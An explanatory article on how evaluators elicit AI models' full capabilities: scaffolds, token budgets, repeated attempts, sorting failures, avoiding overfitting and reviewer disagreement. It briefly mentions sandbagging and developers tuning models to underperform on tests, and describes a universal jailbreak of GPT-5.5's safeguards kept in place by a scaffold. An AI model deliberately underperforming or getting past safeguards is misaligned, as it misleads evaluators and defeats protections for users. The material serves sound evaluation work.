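# Human-led capability elicitation in AI model evaluations, and the access it requires

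## What capability elicitation is and why a test score depends on it

Capability elicitation means getting a trained AI model to perform as well as it can on a test. Evaluators rewrite the instructions, add tools, change the software around the model, allow more attempts, and sometimes train the model a little further. Developers and governments use test scores to judge how dangerous a model could be, and a score depends on both the model and the test setup. Elicitation is human-led when people read the model's attempts and decide what to change next.

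One task from a 2024 evaluation shows most of the parts of capability elicitation. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on 77 tasks. One of the easiest asked for the word behind a SHA-256 hash. SHA-256 turns any text into a string of fixed length, and nobody knows how to run it backwards, so the practical method is to hash candidate words until one matches. A model that can't run code can do little more than guess. METR gave GPT-4o a command line and Python, and the model wrote a sensible script to try every string of up to five lower-case letters. It then submitted the word "fence" without checking it, though one more line of code would have compared the word's hash with the target.

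METR's elicitation guidelines list this kind of failure, in which an agent submits unchecked work with plenty of budget left, among those that are easy to fix. METR suggests having the software show the model how much budget remains and remind it to check its answer. With that reminder, GPT-4o could have seen the mismatch and gone on to longer words, but METR reported no rerun of this attempt. It did try something similar on ten failed runs in which the model had jumped to an unsupported conclusion. Staff rewound each run to the bad step, sampled new actions until one lacked the error, and let the model continue. Four of the ten runs then succeeded.

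The software that METR put around GPT-4o is called a scaffold (OpenAI and some others say "harness"). It runs in a loop. It sends the model the task and the record so far, extracts the next action from the reply, runs it, adds the result to the record and prompts the model again. The full record of an attempt is its transcript, which a person reads to learn why the attempt failed. The few sentences GPT-4o wrote about brute-force search before its script are an example of chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. Each attempt also has a token budget, a cap on how much text the model may read and write, measured in word fragments called tokens. In an earlier experiment, METR (2024) allowed 500,000 tokens per task, at least ten times what it thought an efficient solution would use.

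Unlike a scaffold, fine-tuning changes the model itself. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) uses the term to mean additional training after the main training run, typically on much less data and often to bring out specific skills. For example, evaluators could fine-tune a model to check its work instead of prompting it to do so each time.

A capability is something a model can do under some setup, whether or not it does so in a given run. Elicitation is the effort, after training, to draw it out. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test measured and the performance better elicitation would have reached. A single test can't measure this gap, because the evaluators did not try the better setup. The gap shows up later, when somebody raises the score of an unchanged model. For example, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026)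 reports from earlier work that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% under low elicitation and 62.2% under high elicitation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair problems.

### Two readings of a low score

Passing a test is stronger evidence about a model's capability than failing it. An agent that breaks into a test machine has shown that it can break into that machine, unless it succeeded through luck, leaked answers or a shortcut. If it fails, the model may lack the skill, or the setup may have hidden it. In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, METR's founder told the interviewer, Filan, that models give up, say they can't do this kind of thing, or put a question to a user who does not exist. She doesn't consider any of these a real limit on capability. She also warned that a prompt in a different format from the one used in training can make a model look much dumber than it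 is.

People have made this mistake in public. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 tasks in InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking puzzles at high-school level, which suggested that models had little ability to exploit software. Later that year, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, solved 81 of 85 with ordinary prompting, tools and repeated attempts. They used different models, so the gap between the two studies is weaker evidence than their own comparison, in which GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 tasks with a plain setup and 78 with an improved one. They suspected but could not confirm that some puzzles had leaked into the training data, though a leak would presumably have helped the plain setup too.

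The two readings lead to different decisions about release. When a model looks very capable at hacking or biology, developers may add protections, such as making the public version decline certain requests, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A falsely low score removes the reason to add them. The mistake may also be discovered late. People have drawn hidden capabilities out of models in numerous cases, "sometimes long after initial release", according to *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025). If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) by then, it cannot take them back.

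This is why careful evaluators hesitate to conclude from a modest score that a model lacks a capability. METR found that OpenAI's o1-preview did no better than the best public model it had tested, but still wrote that it "could not confidently upper-bound" the model's capabilities. OpenAI's advice to outside testers, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), similarly treats avoidable under-elicitation as a "measurement failure", because the score no longer measures the capability in question.

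Filan raised the opposite worry with Barnes, that the person who found the winning prompt may have done the hard thinking. Barnes's answer was to improve the setup on development tasks and take the score from separate test tasks. A prompt that helps across a wide range of tasks is fair, since anyone could use it all the time, but a hint for one particular puzzle is not. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) takes the stricter view that gains from a better scaffold are real advances of the whole agent but do not by themselves establish that the underlying model is more capable. That seems right for someone choosing between models, but the distinction matters less for a decision about danger, because an attacker would have the scaffold too.

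### Why METR tests for more than the model does as it stands

In its guidelines, METR aims to score the capabilities that people could plausibly get from a model with some enhancement after training, rather than the model exactly as it is. It gives three reasons.

Someone may modify the model after it is tested. The developer might publish the weights, a thief might steal them, or an employee might alter the model from inside the company. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, and a little effort may be enough to remove habits such as refusing or giving up early. A test that counted those habits as limits would underestimate what the modified model can do.

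Even if the weights are perfectly secure, users will try many clever prompts and tools, and it is hard to put a ceiling on what these might achieve. A widely deployed model has a far larger number of inventive users than an evaluation team can employ.

An outside evaluator may worry that the developer has tuned the model to do badly on the specific tasks in the evaluation while keeping most of the relevant ability. Active elicitation makes this kind of gaming harder, though not impossible, because the evaluator is already looking for ways to recover the missing performance.

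These reasons are stronger in some situations than in others. If a model stays inside a company with good security, outsiders have little chance to modify it or experiment with it, though employees still could. The suspicion of gaming matters mostly when the evaluator and the developer are different organisations. When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation according to them, and it described its recommendations as informed guesses.

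Before GPT-4's release, METR's staff forecast how quickly outsiders would surpass their own elicitation, and Barnes told Filan that the outcome was at the low end of what they had expected. METR's 2024 experiment also suggested that further elicitation brings limited gains, since OpenAI's own training after the base model added far more than METR's later improvements. The InterCode-CTF result suggests larger gains, though on a narrower set of tasks. A fixed allowance for missed ability would therefore be hard to defend, and evaluators have to look at the particular model and tasks.

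### Automated search and tests of behaviour

Automated search is an alternative to human-led elicitation. A program generates prompts or whole scaffolds, scores them and keeps the best. *ReCreate* (2026) argues for this approach because scaffolds designed by hand take a lot of labour and limit performance. When one model was run with several human-designed scaffolds, the best scaffold solved 147 software issues, while 184 were solved by at least one scaffold. The additional 37 seem to show ability that the best scaffold missed, but some of the difference is probably luck. Running several scaffolds gives the model several attempts, and Turtayev and colleagues observed that an agent can solve a task once and fail it the next time with identical settings.

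A person can explain why a model failed. A search that uses only scores cannot easily tell a missing skill from a broken tool or a faulty scoring script, and METR relies on that difference when it sorts failures by cause. The boundary between human-led and automated elicitation is blurry, because models can take over some of the reading. METR found that GPT-4-Turbo, a weaker model than GPT-4o, could spot the unsupported step in all 20 cases tested. Elicitation is still human-led as long as people decide what to change.

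Elicitation also differs from testing a model's propensities, or what it tends to do. Evaluators testing propensities would record GPT-4o's habit of giving up abruptly as a finding, while those testing capability treat it as an obstacle to remove. For the same reason, some outside cyber tests run with lowered safeguards. OpenAI (2026) says this measures underlying capability rather than how public versions ordinarily behave.

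The line between skill and tendency is hard to draw exactly, so Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* offers a practical definition of a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on the score a model will achieve on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. Much of the appeal of capability tests is that if a model cannot do something harmful, its tendencies on that point hardly matter. But the bound holds only if the elicitation was good enough, and if a model deliberately underperforms, its score also depends on its tendencies.

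### Who does the work

Developers' own teams do much of the capability elicitation. They have the fullest access to the model, and they know the prompt format and tools it was trained with. In its guidelines, METR supplies some baseline agents but assumes that companies will have significantly better ones.

Governments have built teams too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studies elicitation for cyber attacks, autonomous systems and criminal misuse. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, runs automated tests of software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. It also coordinates work across government on cyber, chemical and biological dangers (NIST, 2026).

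Outside groups also test models. METR concentrates on what models can do autonomously. Apollo Research has tested OpenAI's models for sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. Palisade Research, where Turtayev and colleagues work, studies hacking among other capabilities. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots among the company's reasons for inviting such groups. Andrew Freedman, who leads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. How much these groups can try depends on the access developers give them.

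Evaluators do not share a settled method of elicitation. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says that current methods are "often inconsistent and poorly transferable across models and tasks", so lessons from one experiment do not accumulate. METR had a similar problem in 2024. Two publicly available scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's own very simple one with the same model, and METR concluded that slightly different prompting or scaffolding can easily make results worse by accident. METR had also developed its techniques mainly on GPT-4 and then applied them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it acknowledged that equal effort on the older model might have raised its scores.

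Elicitation is now partly standardised. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, includes elicitation experiments among the steps of running an automated evaluation. AISI's checklist for its own researchers covers using a proper baseline, running a pilot study, reporting negative as well as positive results, designing prompts and repairing egregious failures. The more intuitive and creative parts remain "evolving norms", which AISI has left to a working group.

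## Setting the claim, the assumed user and the budget

Evaluators have to decide what they want to claim from a test before the first run, because the right setup depends on that claim. *Best Practice* (NAAIMES, 2026) gives the same advice, because the purpose of a test affects every later choice, from the tasks to the scoring. The claim also determines whose use of the model the test should imitate, and how much computing to assume that person could afford.

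### What the evaluators want to claim

OpenAI's 2026 guidance for outside testers separates three kinds of claim, each of which needs a different setup: what a model can do under strong elicitation, how models compare, and how well safeguards withstand attack.

To find out what a model can do, OpenAI recommends testing it with the strongest scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better on the company's cyber ranges (practice networks that a model attacks over many steps) when the scaffold used compaction, so testing without it would have underestimated the model. Compaction condenses the record of a long run so that the important parts still fit in what the model can read at once.

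To compare models, evaluators hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and use either one scaffold or a small set chosen in advance, so that differences in scores are more likely to come from the models themselves. METR does this when it measures time horizons, using the same tasks, scoring and small set of scaffolds for every model in a batch. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person typically takes, that an agent is expected to complete with a given probability. METR retested the models when it moved to new evaluation software. But a shared scaffold may lack something that one model needs, and evaluators disagree about how fair such comparisons are. NAAIMES says that scoring should always be identical, but that prompts and settings may differ between models if the aim is to see what each can do.

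Safeguards are protections around a model, such as filters and monitors. To claim that they work, testers have to attack them as a real adversary would. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that gets past the safeguards on many requests. According to OpenAI, they then used Codex, the company's coding agent, to build a scaffold that inserted the pattern into the conversation and kept it there from turn to turn. If they had tried only simple prompts, they could have claimed only that the safeguards resist simple prompts. However, an attack with an unrealistic budget may make a problem look more likely or worse than it is.

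A score from one kind of test may not support another kind of claim. If model A solves 40% of tasks and model B solves 30% with a shared setup, A is better under that setup, but either model might solve more with a different one. Some evaluators don't need to know the maximum. A company choosing a model for customer service wants prompts and tasks that resemble its customers' requests, and it probably cares about the average result. NAAIMES suggests worst-case statistics for people assessing risk.

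### Whose effort to imitate

UK AISI uses elicitation experiments to estimate what different malicious actors could get from a model. These actors differ in their technical ability to apply elicitation techniques, their subject knowledge, which helps them write good prompts and judge the answers, and how much computing they can pay for. They also differ in how much time they have, and someone with months to spare can rebuild a scaffold many times.

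Evaluators can turn such a description into a test setup. To imitate a curious amateur, they might use the public version of the model with its standard tools and a few attempts. To imitate a well-funded criminal group, they might build a custom scaffold, have a specialist write the prompts, and allow hundreds of long attempts.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for models that could cause severe harm. OpenAI tries to approximate everything that the adversary in its threat model (its account of who might cause the harm, and how) could extract from the model. It tests with the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, and the best available scaffolds. Testing also depends on the access people will have, so evaluators should fine-tune the model too if OpenAI plans to release the weights. Constantin (2026) reported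 in August that the company was revising the framework, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework in September to classify the company's model Astra.

The framework's thresholds assume different users. In biology, the threshold for "High" capability concerns novices with basic technical training who want to make a known biological or chemical weapon. The "Critical" threshold includes experts who want to develop a new one. Evaluators testing for the novice threshold have to be careful about help that a novice wouldn't have. If a virologist writes the prompts and picks out the sound answers, the result partly reflects the virologist's ability. Evaluators can still use the best scaffold, because a novice can download one that an expert built.

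OpenAI's framework gives a planned release of the weights as its example of when to fine-tune. A developer that read this narrowly could skip fine-tuning for a model it meant to keep closed, and its evaluation result would then not cover the thieves and insiders mentioned in METR's guidelines.

OpenAI puts more effort into testing some releases than others. Every model covered by the framework goes through automated tests, and the company decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. An internal advisory group can then ask for "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies. OpenAI treats any one round of elicitation as a "lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people keep finding better scaffolds and techniques. It reassesses its tests as these methods improve.

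### How much to let the model spend

Until late 2025, raising an agent's token budget rarely changed the result, because agents lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how this changed for hacking tasks. AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, each ran a selection of their private tasks with unusually large budgets of 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns (rounds of the scaffold's loop) at Irregular. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so equal gains become more and more expensive.

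Longer attacks show a similar pattern. AISI's cyber ranges are small company networks without defenders, in which the attacker already has a foothold. OpenAI reports that raising the budget on these ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at the highest budget. The 59% figure is the largest gain, so it shouldn't be read as typical.

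In a separate range test, AISI averaged results over ten runs each for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with up to 100 million tokens per run. Models kept making progress across the budgets tested. Four other models had only five runs each at the larger budgets, and runs for two of the oldest, GPT-4o and Sonnet 3.7, stopped at 10 million tokens. It is therefore clearer that larger budgets help than how much they help any one model.

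If a model's score is still rising at the largest token budget tested, that score is a lower bound on what the model can do. When a run reaches its token cap, the scaffold stops it and the scorer records a failure, though the model might have succeeded with another million tokens. Any run that succeeded within the cap would also have succeeded under a higher one, assuming the model doesn't act differently when it knows it has more tokens to use. So, apart from luck, a higher cap can only raise the success rate or leave it the same.

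A flat curve can also mislead, because the apparent plateau may come from a timeout or a limit on turns, as *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns. A model allowed 100 million tokens but only 50 turns may run out of turns long before it runs out of tokens. Some plateaus are probably real, though. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, every model levelled off within its usual budget on HealthBench, a healthcare test. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Even there, it notes, METR's results suggest that the gains may not continue for all software tasks.

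A fixed token cap affects the longest tasks first. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. At that rate, the 500,000 tokens that METR allowed per task in 2024 would run out on many hour-long tasks.

The cap also changes estimates of time horizons. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of hacking task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so progress over the past year looked about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A small budget can therefore hide much of the difference between an old model and a new one, even when both are tested with the same setup.

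A single run is affordable even with a large token budget. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. The expense comes from the number of runs. Running 50 tasks 10 times each at $10 a run would cost $5,000 for one model and one setup.

### Repeated attempts and cost per success

An attacker who fails can often try again. Suppose that a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is:

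1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A hypothetical model succeeds 5% of the time, and each attempt costs $40. In twenty attempts, it has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

Irregular has proposed cost per success as a measure of whether an attack is worth the money. AISI defines it as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost per success is c/p, which here is $40/0.05 = $800. Twenty attempts also cost $800 and produce one success on average, but there is a 36% chance that all of them fail. For a 95% chance of at least one success, the attacker needs 59 attempts, which cost $2,360. Someone who expected to steal $50,000 would pay that, so an attack can be worthwhile even with a 5% success rate.

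The calculation assumes that the attacker can recognise a success, which is often possible in hacking but harder when picking the best of several uncertain answers. It also assumes that a failed attempt doesn't spoil the next one, as it would if a defender noticed the intrusion and closed the hole. Finally, p has to be the success rate on one task. A model that always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others also averages 5%, but repeated attempts won't improve its results.

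Evaluators can use the same number of tokens on one long attempt or on many short ones. To show how much budgets can matter, AISI imagines a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If those were its rates on a single task, 25 short attempts would use the same 50 million tokens as one long attempt and give a 72% chance of at least one success, so the short attempts would be better. A long attempt is better for The Last Ones, a cyber range that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so repeated 2-million-token attempts would probably all have failed.

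AISI suggests calculating cost per success at several budgets. With a very small budget the model hardly ever succeeds, so each success is expensive. The cost falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. AISI recommends looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success, to get a good estimate of capability without overspending. That budget suits an estimate of what an attack would cost, but it is a worse choice for a claim about what the model can do at all, because a rich attacker may keep spending beyond it.

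### When every run fails

If no run succeeds, evaluators can't calculate a cost per success, but they can work out how high the success rate might still be. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 failures, the bound on the success rate is about 14%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick approximation, here 15%. At a 14% success rate and $40 per run, a success costs about $290 on average. An evaluator could therefore spend $800 on 20 runs, see no successes, and still not have ruled out an attack that costs less than $300. The invented model above, with its 5% success rate, would fail all 20 runs about a third of the time.

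| Attempts | Total cost at $40 each | Chance of at least one success if the true rate is 5% | Upper bound on the true rate if every attempt fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $200 | 23% | 45% |
| 10 | $400 | 40% | 26% |
| 20 | $800 | 64% | 14% |
| 59 | $2,360 | 95% | 5% |

To bring the bound below 1%, evaluators would need 299 failures in a row, which would cost $11,960 at the same price.

The bound applies only to the setup that produced the failures, meaning the same task, prompt, tools, scaffold and token budget. More runs reduce the uncertainty about that setup's success rate, but they can't show what a better setup would achieve. For example, a thousand failed runs on The Last Ones with a cap of 10 million tokens would put the bound at about 0.3%. That estimate would be sound for that cap but couldn't be extended to larger ones. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which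 completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

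## How evaluators find and fix failures by hand

To improve a setup by hand, evaluators run the model on development tasks, read the transcripts of its failures, identify the main causes, change one thing and run the tasks again. They repeat this until they meet a stopping rule, then run the finished setup on the test tasks and report that score.

### From the baseline to the test tasks

Suppose a team has 20 development tasks in hacking, and the model first solves 5 of them with a plain scaffold. That score is the baseline the team needs to measure how much its later work adds. In its July 2025 checklist, UK AISI asks researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study and choose a specific type of analysis.

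NAAIMES also recommends starting with a few tasks, which are enough to reveal a bug or a missing record before it spoils an expensive run. The team can compare these early results with the developer's published scores. A large difference may mean that the company hosting the model is running a degraded version, for example one that accepts less text.

The team then reads the transcripts of the 15 failed attempts. In six of them, the model tried to use a program that its machine didn't have. The team installs the program and runs all 20 tasks again, and the model solves 8. If the team had also rewritten the prompt, it wouldn't know which change had helped, and a bad prompt might have cancelled part of the gain from the new program.

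Even when evaluators change only one thing, an improvement from 5 to 8 may be luck, since identical runs can end differently. According to METR's example protocol for testing autonomous abilities, this happens even at temperature zero, the setting at which a model should always pick its most likely next word. Doing more runs and reading the transcripts would help to check whether it was luck. If the model used the new program in the three runs that newly succeeded, the change probably caused the improvement.

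NAAIMES asks evaluators to record what they changed, why, and what happened to the results, including for settings they later dropped. AISI's researchers report negative results so that colleagues don't repeat failed ideas. They also fix egregious failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try every prompt technique that might improve the score.

NAAIMES calls tuning on the tasks that produce the final score "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. Its guidance, which points to AISI's protocol for details, suggests splitting the tasks three ways:

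- 2 to 5 tasks to experiment with by hand
- 70–80% of the tasks for tuning the setup
- 20–30% for the final score, which evaluators don't look at while they are tuning

These shares are a rule of thumb, and the absolute numbers matter more. With 50 tasks in total, the final set would contain only 10 to 15, so each task would be worth about 7 to 10 percentage points. A team with thousands of questions wouldn't need to use 70% of them for tuning. AISI's checklist also warns about data leakage between the sets and about tuning on tasks that differ in kind from the test tasks.

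### Spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs

METR's 2024 guidelines set out in more detail what to do with each failure. The evaluator begins with basic elicitation, which means fine-tuning the model to follow instructions and use tools, and giving it the best scaffold available. At a minimum, the model needs a command line, room to reason step by step and some way to manage tasks too long for it to read at once. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, the evaluator uses the one that performs best. METR then divides the remaining failures into three types.

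A spurious failure has little to do with the model's ability and has an easy fix that works on almost any set of tasks. In one of METR's examples, a bug in the scaffold cuts off part of the task instructions. In another, the model stops and waits for an absent human to approve its plan. The model may also lack today's date or an explanation of how its tools work, which evaluators could add to every prompt. METR also counts refusals as spurious.

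METR calls a failure "real" when it has no obvious fix and it is unclear whether more elicitation would help. The model may misunderstand a difficult technical concept, know too little about the subject, or fail to use something it read much earlier in the task. The name is slightly misleading, because the category includes failures caused by the scaffold. A model that loses track of a long task might succeed with better memory software, but someone would first have to design and build it.

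A tradeoff is a failure that is easy to fix for one task or group of tasks, but the fix may cause problems elsewhere. For example, an agent that checks every step for mistakes can run out of tokens before it finishes. Telling it to check less would help on long tasks but hurt on tasks where one mistake ruins the result. In another example, a browsing tool misreads certain websites, each of which needs its own extra code. METR treats this as a tradeoff, even though it looks like a bug, because a team could keep adding code for exactly the websites in its tasks.

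METR always counts software bugs as spurious failures, but the model's bad habits are harder to classify. METR says that an attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct a spurious habit, and that it should be possible to train GPT-4 to recognise it. The habit should also recur, mostly in the same direction. One sentence in the prompt might correct a model that always expects tasks to be easier than they are. But no single sentence could correct a model that overestimates the tokens it needs on some tasks and underestimates them on others, and METR lists this as a real failure.

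The three types call for different treatment:

| Type of failure | On development tasks | On test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Fix or patch over every one | Correct every one that appears |
| Real | Make a good-faith effort to reduce them | Leave them as failures |
| Tradeoff | Either treat as spurious, or try to fix at least the five most important types | Correct them if treating them as spurious; otherwise leave them as failures |

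METR allows evaluators to correct a run on the test tasks in three ways. They can fix the cause and rerun the task, patch over the bad step and let the model continue from there, or count the run as a success. For instance, if the model is waiting for approval, an evaluator could patch over that step by telling it to go ahead. METR's step-by-step instructions also let evaluators decide, during development, to patch over a particular real failure on both sets of tasks. Using this option freely could hide most failures, so readers need to know when evaluators have used it.

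Before moving to the test tasks, the evaluator must deal with every spurious failure on the development tasks and address all the major types of failure. If new types keep emerging, the evaluator can address only the five largest causes instead of all the major types. Otherwise the work might never end, because an agent that gets past one obstacle often reaches another. On the test tasks, the evaluator must summarize what went wrong in each run that counts as a failure, and an outside reviewer can check the summaries against the transcripts.

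The three types were among METR's informed guesses. It hadn't confirmed by experiment that they are natural groups or that they respond to elicitation as it expected. METR still used them later in 2024 to sort 152 of GPT-4o's failed runs, and judged 78 spurious, 68 real and 6 tradeoffs. It also grouped the runs by theme, and the five most common themes, led by bad reasoning, accounted for about 74% of the failures.

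This exercise showed that people can apply the scheme, but not that they sorted the failures correctly. Labeling a failure "spurious" means predicting that an easy fix would work. When METR rewound ten failed runs to correct an unsupported conclusion, only four went on to succeed. Many of o1-preview's failures still looked fixable after METR had improved the scaffold, which was one reason METR set no upper bound on the model's capabilities.

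METR still looks for spurious failures, but no longer relies on people reading every transcript. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it combined three methods of searching transcripts, according to *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a guide with contributors from METR, AISI and CAISI. The guide cites a 2025 METR report for the term "spurious failures".

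### How the sorting changes a score

Imagine that another team has finished its development work and runs 40 test tasks. The model solves 12 and fails 28. After reading the transcripts, the team sorts the failures into 9 spurious, 6 tradeoffs and 13 real. Its score now depends on what it does about them:

| What the team does | Tasks counted as solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects nothing | 12 | 30% |
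| Fixes and reruns the 9 spurious failures, of which 6 succeed | 18 | 45% |
| Counts all 9 spurious failures as successes | 21 | 52.5% |
| Counts the spurious failures and the tradeoffs as successes | 27 | 67.5% |

METR's guidelines permit any of the three corrected scores, as long as the team decided during development how to treat tradeoffs. If a company had promised to add protections once a model reached 50%, this model would need them under two of the four methods, so it makes sense to choose the method before anyone sees the test results.

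Counting a repaired run as a success is generous, because it assumes that nothing else would have gone wrong after the fix. In this example, three of the nine repaired runs still failed. If only 40% succeeded, as with the runs that METR rewound, the nine reruns would add between three and four successes and bring the score to about 39%. This estimate is rough, because a model that has jumped to a conclusion may have deeper problems than one with a broken tool.

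Rerunning only failed tasks can also inflate the score, because some would succeed on a second attempt without any repair. If the model had a 20% chance of solving each of the nine tasks on a second attempt with the old setup, the team should expect about two successes by chance. The 12 solved tasks aren't rerun, so none of them can turn into failures and offset these gains. The team could avoid this bias by rerunning all 40 tasks with the repaired setup. A check that takes fewer runs is to also rerun the nine failures without the repair and count how many succeed.

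The labels matter at least as much as the method. Suppose the team counts spurious failures as successes, which gives a score of 52.5%. If a strict reviewer decides that four of the nine spurious failures are really failures of reasoning, the score falls to 42.5%. If a lenient reviewer finds that four of the 13 real failures began with a garbled message from a tool, it rises to 62.5%. The two reviewers differ by 20 points after reading the same 28 transcripts. GPT-4o had a larger share of spurious failures than this invented model. If half of the 28 failures were spurious, counting them as successes would give 65%.

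A statistical margin of error doesn't account for any of this. For 12 successes in 40 tasks, the usual 95% interval runs from about 18% to 45%, and it reflects only chance in which tasks the team chose and how the runs turned out. The gap between the lowest and highest scores in the table is wider than that interval.

How evaluators count runs can also largely determine real results. In 2026, METR gave three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each treating one class of runs differently. Counting those runs as successes pushed the estimate beyond 270 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

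### Overfitting and hints

When a team reads a development transcript, it learns about both the model and that particular task. If the team then changes the setup in ways that depend on details of the development tasks, the setup is overfitted. For example, a team might notice that several of its hacking tasks keep a password in a configuration file, and tell the model to search those files first. The development score could rise from 5 of 20 to 15 of 20 while the test score hardly changes.

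When a team overfits its agent to the development tasks, the development score overestimates the model. The test score may underestimate it, because the agent wastes tokens searching configuration files when the test tasks hide their passwords elsewhere. METR lists a development score far above the test score as a warning sign, and evaluators can follow it up by running a less specialised version of the agent on the test tasks. METR's example protocol also suggests writing extra tasks to train on, so that the team can keep the development tasks for checking whether its changes carry over.

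Hints let the evaluators' own knowledge affect the score more directly. Barnes accepted prompts that help across many tasks but not hints for one puzzle. METR's guidelines similarly treat it as a real failure when a model lacks a fact that matters for only one task.

Many useful hints fall between general advice and help with a particular task. Advice to decode any text that looks scrambled would help with many hacking puzzles but not much else. It is probably fair if the claim is about attackers, who could put the same advice in their own prompts. It would be harder to defend if the team had added it after seeing that half of its test tasks contained scrambled text. One check is whether someone who knew the subject but had never seen the tasks might have written the same hint.

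The same concern applies to repairs made after the test run. METR tells evaluators to fix spurious failures on the test tasks, which requires reading those transcripts. NAAIMES tells evaluators not to look at the final set while they are tuning. Evaluators can follow both instructions if they have finished tuning and the repairs are general. Fixing a scoring script that rejects correct answers doesn't help the model with the task, but adding a paragraph of advice to the prompt might. Once the team starts rewriting prompts in response to test failures, it needs new test tasks.

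### When reviewers disagree

Reviewers often have to judge why a model failed from incomplete evidence. Suppose an agent misreads a long error message, tries the wrong repair five times and gives up with half its tokens left. One reviewer may blame the scaffold for showing the whole message at once, which METR would class as a tradeoff. Another may see a real failure of reasoning, and a third may call the failure spurious because the agent quit early. METR lists giving up on a task with plenty of tokens left as a spurious failure, but giving up too easily on one approach as a tradeoff, so reviewers who use its lists may still disagree.

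The team can find out how serious the problem is by having two people sort the failures separately. Dubois and colleagues recommend several raters for any label that requires judgement. They say raters should ideally not know what result the researcher expects, and that disagreements between raters can show where the written definitions need work.

Raw agreement overstates how well the reviewers are doing, because they would sometimes agree by chance. A common correction is:

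(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the 40-task example, suppose two reviewers each label 9 of the 28 failures as spurious, 6 as tradeoffs and 13 as real, and they agree on 21 of them, or 75%. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would agree about 36% of the time, since (9/28)² + (6/28)² + (13/28)² ≈ 0.36. Corrected for chance, their agreement is about 0.61, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The seven disputed tasks could change the score by up to 17.5 points, so the team would do well to publish the range of possible scores and explain how it settled the disagreements.

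Evaluators sometimes must also discard a success, for example when a scoring bug accepts a wrong answer. METR sets a higher bar for this, because an evaluator who wanted a low score could call inconvenient successes spurious. It recommends changing and rerunning a task only if there is a clear bug or a new human attempt shows the task has become much easier.

### Reading thousands of transcripts

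METR's example protocol has somebody read every run that scores below the maximum. This is feasible for 28 failures, but evaluations are often far larger. The AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) describes a study in which nine models attempted each of 71 hacking tasks ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts, many of them longer than 10,000 words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need more than 4,000 hours, or over two years of full-time work, to read 6,390 transcripts of 10,000 words each. The attempts stopped at 2.5 million tokens, so today's runs of 50 or 100 million tokens could leave much longer transcripts.

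AISI's staff first read a sample of failed attempts from ten tasks. Different models tended to fail in different ways. One wavered between approaches, another repeated the same tool calls, and others gave up and wrote long farewell messages. The staff then used software to count messages and tool calls across all the transcripts, and found several problems that the pass rates didn't show.

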